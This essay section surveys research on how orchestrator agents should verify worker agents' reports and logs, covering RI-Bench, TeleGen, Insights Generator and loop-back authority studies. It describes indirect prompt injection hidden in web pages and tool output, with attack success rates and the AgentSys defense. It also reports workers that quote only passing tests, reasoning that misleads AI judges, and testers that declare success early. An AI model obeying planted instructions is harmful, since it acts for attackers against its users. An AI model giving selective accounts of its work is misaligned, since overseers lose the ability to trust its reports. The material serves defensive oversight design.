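The generic reviews accounted for only about 17 points of the 48%, because agents that saw the paper and no reviews still disagreed with the conference 31% of the time. The conference may also have been wrong about some papers. Among agents told their duties, 28% followed the majority, fewer than the 34% that disagreed with the conference after seeing only the paper, so the reviews no longer increased disagreement. But the same instructions made agents less willing to accept a good majority. When three specific reviews supported the conference's decision, agreement fell from 99% to 91%.

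Claude Opus 5 followed the generic majority in 20% of decisions, no more than it would have from the paper alone. GLM-5.3 did so in 71%, 47 points more than from the paper alone.

The agents could recognise a better argument. With two reviews on each side, they leaned towards the more specific pair, even when it argued against the conference's decision. But a large enough majority outweighed this preference. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents followed the generic side 28% of the time when it led by two reviews to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. Removing the reviewers' scores made almost no difference.

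An orchestrator reading twenty logs could mistake one source for many. If fifteen workers found the same wrong figure on the same web page, their logs would look like fifteen separate confirmations. The orchestrator has to check for shared sources, as intelligence analysts do.

Adding a second agent to the chain hardly helped. With ordinary instructions, the program chair agent's decision matched the area chair agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Both agents read the same material, so the second check was barely independent of the first.

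The agents did much better on errors they could look up. In another part of RI-Bench, agents wrote rulings on real US Supreme Court cases after the researchers had put a false statement, usually about the lower court's decision, into one lawyer's argument. The case record contained the correct fact. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the error, and the true rate may be lower, because human readers confirmed just 5 of the 15 repetitions they checked. But the models may have remembered these cases from training instead of consulting the record. Only 9% of rulings corrected the lawyer when agents had ordinary instructions, and 25% did when agents had a list of duties.

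In the third part, agents wrote reports on parliamentary inquiries from witnesses' evidence. Each key claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. When agents cited such a claim, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when their instructions listed their duties. These rates are useful mainly for comparing models, because the three human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limitation.

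RI-Bench used material the researchers had prepared in advance and had no comparison without a hierarchy, so it can't show that the senior role caused the failures. Still, it suggests that an orchestrator should use logs mostly for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a worker ran the tests, rather than for judging whether the worker's general approach was sound.

### Stovepiping between agents

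A log is raw material, like an exile's story about Iraqi weapons, because nobody has checked where each part of it came from. Some of it is the worker's reasoning, which is another self-report. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that a worker's reasoning can badly mislead AI judges that see it. The commands the worker ran and their output are better evidence.

Raw logs can also be dangerous because strangers write much of the tool output in them. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. If a worker fetches the page, its log will contain the instructions. An orchestrator that opens the log to check the worker then reads them too, and it may have tools that the worker lacks.

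Planted text becomes more dangerous the longer it stays in an agent's context, since the agent rereads it before every step. Wen and colleagues looked at tasks in which an undefended agent called four tools. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text arrived with the first tool's output, 15% when it arrived with the second, and 6% when it arrived with the third.

Their system, AgentSys, therefore never puts raw tool output into the main agent's context. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the facts it needs and their types, for example a colleague's name and email address, both as text. The tool's output goes to a temporary worker, which extracts those facts and returns them in a fixed format. The main agent rejects any reply that doesn't parse in that format.

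If the worker wants to use another tool that could change something, such as one that sends email, a separate checker must approve the call. The checker sees the user's request and a list of the tool calls so far, but none of the raw output, so text hidden in a web page can't influence it directly. If the checker refuses, another step removes anything that looks like an instruction from the raw output, and the worker tries again.

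This defense cut the attackers' success rate from 30.7% to 0.8% on a standard test of such attacks, run with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agent also completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without protection. Most of the drop in successful attacks came from keeping raw output away from the main agent. That separation alone cut the success rate to 2.2%, though the agent then completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks. Two stricter rival designs stopped every attack but completed 30% and 6% of ordinary tasks.

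The fixed format limits what workers can send but doesn't check whether the content is true or safe. A text field can still contain a false address or a sentence that an attacker wrote. AgentSys keeps the raw page from the main agent, which protects it from hostile text on the page but also prevents it from checking workers against the raw facts, so it can't catch a worker that copies the wrong address.

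### Between the report and the log

Developers can give an orchestrator more than a report but less than a full log in several ways, which the table compares for the team of twenty workers. Its illustrative figures assume that the orchestrator opens three files of 10,000 tokens or five linked passages of 2,000, that quotations add 500 tokens to each report, and that a compressed log and a set of tested findings have 5,000 tokens each.

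| Design | Tokens the orchestrator reads beyond the 20,000 in the reports | Tokens other agents read | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every log | 2,000,000 | None | The orchestrator checks whatever it notices |
| Files passed by reference | 30,000 | None | The orchestrator checks the files it opens |
| Reports that quote tool output | 10,000 | None | A short program checks that each quotation is in the log |
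| Summaries with links to the log | 10,000 | None if the workers write them, otherwise 2,000,000 | The orchestrator checks the passages it opens |
| Compressed logs | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | Another agent picks what is relevant but doesn't check whether it is true |
| Separate readers who test findings | 5,000 | 2,000,000 or more | The readers test each finding against every log |

Passing files by reference means a worker saves its full results in a file and sends the orchestrator only the file's location. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, credits the idea to the research system described in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), in which several Claude agents search in parallel. The method saves the work of having one model after another retell the same results. Anthropic compares this retelling to a game of telephone, as Tullock did for government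 offices. According to the slides, source links, qualifications and open questions disappear first. In RI-Bench, many limitations disappeared after a single retelling. A file keeps these details, but nobody has checked it, and neither the slides nor Anthropic's article measures how much the method improves results.

A report that quotes tool output is easier to check. The slides suggest asking a worker for at most five claims, each with its web address and the exact supporting passage. A worker can also attach a short receipt that lists its evidence, the commands it ran and the questions it left open. The orchestrator can then reject a report with no evidence before starting any further work. A program can search the log for each quotation with very little computation. Xie and colleagues also required the AI that scored their rulings and reports to quote the passage it was judging, and they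 ignored its verdict if the quotation wasn't in the text.

This check catches invented evidence but not selective evidence. A worker can accurately quote the one test that passed and leave out the two that failed, much as the Pentagon's staff left out the analysts' objections. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by asking for the output of every test or by searching the log for failures itself.

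Summaries with links let the reader go from a short account of each step to the part of the log behind it. For *InconLens* (2026), Yan, Wen and colleagues interviewed five developers who build and debug teams of agents. The developers wanted an overview first, but said they needed the original logs to find out what had gone wrong. Their tool marks milestones that recur across several runs of a task, such as the point at which an agent has worked out how a database is organised. A developer can then see where a failed run departed from a successful one and open the log there. The evidence is a case study and expert interviews, and the users were people, so it is unclear how well an orchestrator would use such links.

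*TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measurement of compressed logs. One AI agent built web applications, a second tested them in a browser, and a third repaired the faults. An agent also added logging to a copy of each application to record what happened after every click. The researchers then varied what the repairing agent saw.

| What the repairing agent saw | Tasks that worked afterwards, out of 647 | Share | Tokens per project |
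|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each task had passed or failed | 438 | 67.7% | 991,000 |
| The same, with raw logs | 484 | 74.8% | 1,482,000 |
| The same, with a brief that another agent wrote from the logs | 493 | 76.2% | 1,458,000 |

Most of the gain came from having the logs. Adding the brief helped solve nine more tasks, a difference that could be luck, and reduced token use by only 1.6%. The full system cost about 41 cents per project, compared with 28 cents for repair without logs. It solved 106 tasks that repair without logs had failed, but failed 51 that the simpler method had solved.

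The logs helped most with faults that looked alike from outside. In one application, the testing agent couldn't record a call with a client. The log showed that the client list had loaded but nothing happened afterwards, so the fault was in the drop-down menu, not the data. The repairing agent replaced the menu with clickable cards, and the task worked. These logs were also unusually trustworthy because the running program produced them. An agent that summarizes another agent's log also has to deal with that agent's excuses, and may drop the one line that contradicts them.

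### Readers who test what they find

The most thorough design uses separate agents to read the logs and test their own conclusions. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to find faults that recur across many runs of an agent. Scout agents read a sample of logs and suggest patterns. An investigator then measures one suggested pattern in every log, using both program code and a language model, and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed findings reach the report, each with a count and the identifiers of the logs that support it. The orchestrator reads very little of the logs itself.

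In one analysis, 94 of 112 wrong answers that used computer code came from code that ran without errors but modelled the problem wrongly. A worker could truthfully report that such code had worked. Because the count covers every log, the orchestrator also learns how often the pattern is absent.

To test whether the reports were useful, the researchers gave them to software engineers who had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent initially solved 27.0% of test tasks. Six engineers with a report from Insights Generator raised this by an average of 30.4 percentage points, and six with a report from a rival system raised it by 16.2. The rival also used scouts and investigators, but they sent back short summaries, and nobody retested the findings against all the logs. Chance differences among the engineers probably don't explain the gap, but everyone in a group received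 the same report, so the experiment compared only two reports. Another pair from the same systems might have differed less.

The advantage was much smaller on longer professional tasks. Eight engineers with each kind of report had two hours to change the agent. It solved 19.4% of tasks before the changes, 20.5% after changes based on Insights Generator's reports and 18.4% after changes based on the rival's. Twelve experts also rated individual findings from the two systems without knowing their source, and the average ratings were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

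Testing is also expensive. An analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes, while three simpler systems cost $8, $26 and $38. On the longer tasks, Manglik and colleagues spent about $174 on each round of analysis, and with a $50 limit none of the systems clearly improved the agent. A cheaper model cut the cost to between $8 and $19. Such spending may be worthwhile for a fault that affects thousands of future runs, but is too much for checking one worker's report on a small job.

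For a single report, the orchestrator can send an agent to test the finished work without reading the log. Anthropic recommends this because the tester needs little background, but warns that testers tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It advises explicitly requiring the complete set of tests. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a checker with no stated criteria will approve whatever it receives.

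### Sending work back

An orchestrator that doubts a piece of work can ask the worker to redo it. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether this power improves the result. Teams of five AI agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product details and customer reviews. Two teams with the same models in the same roles each wrote a report on every laptop. The manager agent in one team could reject work and order up to two revisions, while the manager in the other could only comment.

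The teams whose manager could send work back used 51.5% more tokens and did no better on any measure of quality. AI judges rated their reports slightly less useful (4.62 out of 5, versus 4.72). Their first drafts were indistinguishable from the other teams' reports, so the difference appeared during revision. Writers who had to revise typically kept 88% of the draft and added qualifications. The final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could".

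The drop in quality is less certain than the extra cost. The AI judges agreed only weakly on the scores, and two people who compared 20 pairs of reports preferred the other teams' version in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. The researchers counted cautious words without checking whether the caution was justified, so the extra qualifications might even have made some reports more accurate.

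The manager also had very little to correct. All but one of the 86 reports stated every technical specification correctly, and the rest of their content was analysis with no answer to check against. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the power to send work back is worthwhile only when the manager can verify something. They suggest that a failed check, such as a missing section or an unsupported claim, should trigger a revision, rather than the manager's general opinion of the draft. A line in the log that contradicts the report would count as a failed check, but they haven't yet tested whether revisions triggered this way turn out better.
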